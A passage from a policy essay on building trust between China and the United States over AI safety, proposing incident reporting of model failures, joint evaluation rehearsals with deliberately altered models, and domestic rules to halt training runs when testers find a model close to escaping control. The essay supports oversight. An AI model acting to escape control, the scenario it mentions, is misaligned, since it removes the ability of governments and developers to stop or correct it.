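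Behaviour would be more convincing than any text. If China used the incident channel to report a failure by a Chinese model before foreign journalists discovered it, Beijing would be accepting embarrassment to support the arrangement. The same goes for an American alert about an American model. The institutes could also hold a rehearsal, in which an outside team gave both of them the same set of altered models, some of them dangerous, and asked for findings within a week. If their findings largely agreed and both governments allowed the results to be released, negotiators would know that the institutes could reach a common view and that their governments would tolerate it.

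A domestic law would be stronger evidence, because it would bind a country's own companies. Neither China nor the United States has a public rule that requires an official to stop a training run when testers find that a model is close to escaping control. If one country adopted such a rule and named the institute whose finding would trigger it, the other would have good reason to think the first intended to comply with the treaty. The best evidence would be a leading Chinese or American laboratory pausing a valuable run because of a test that the other country had helped write.
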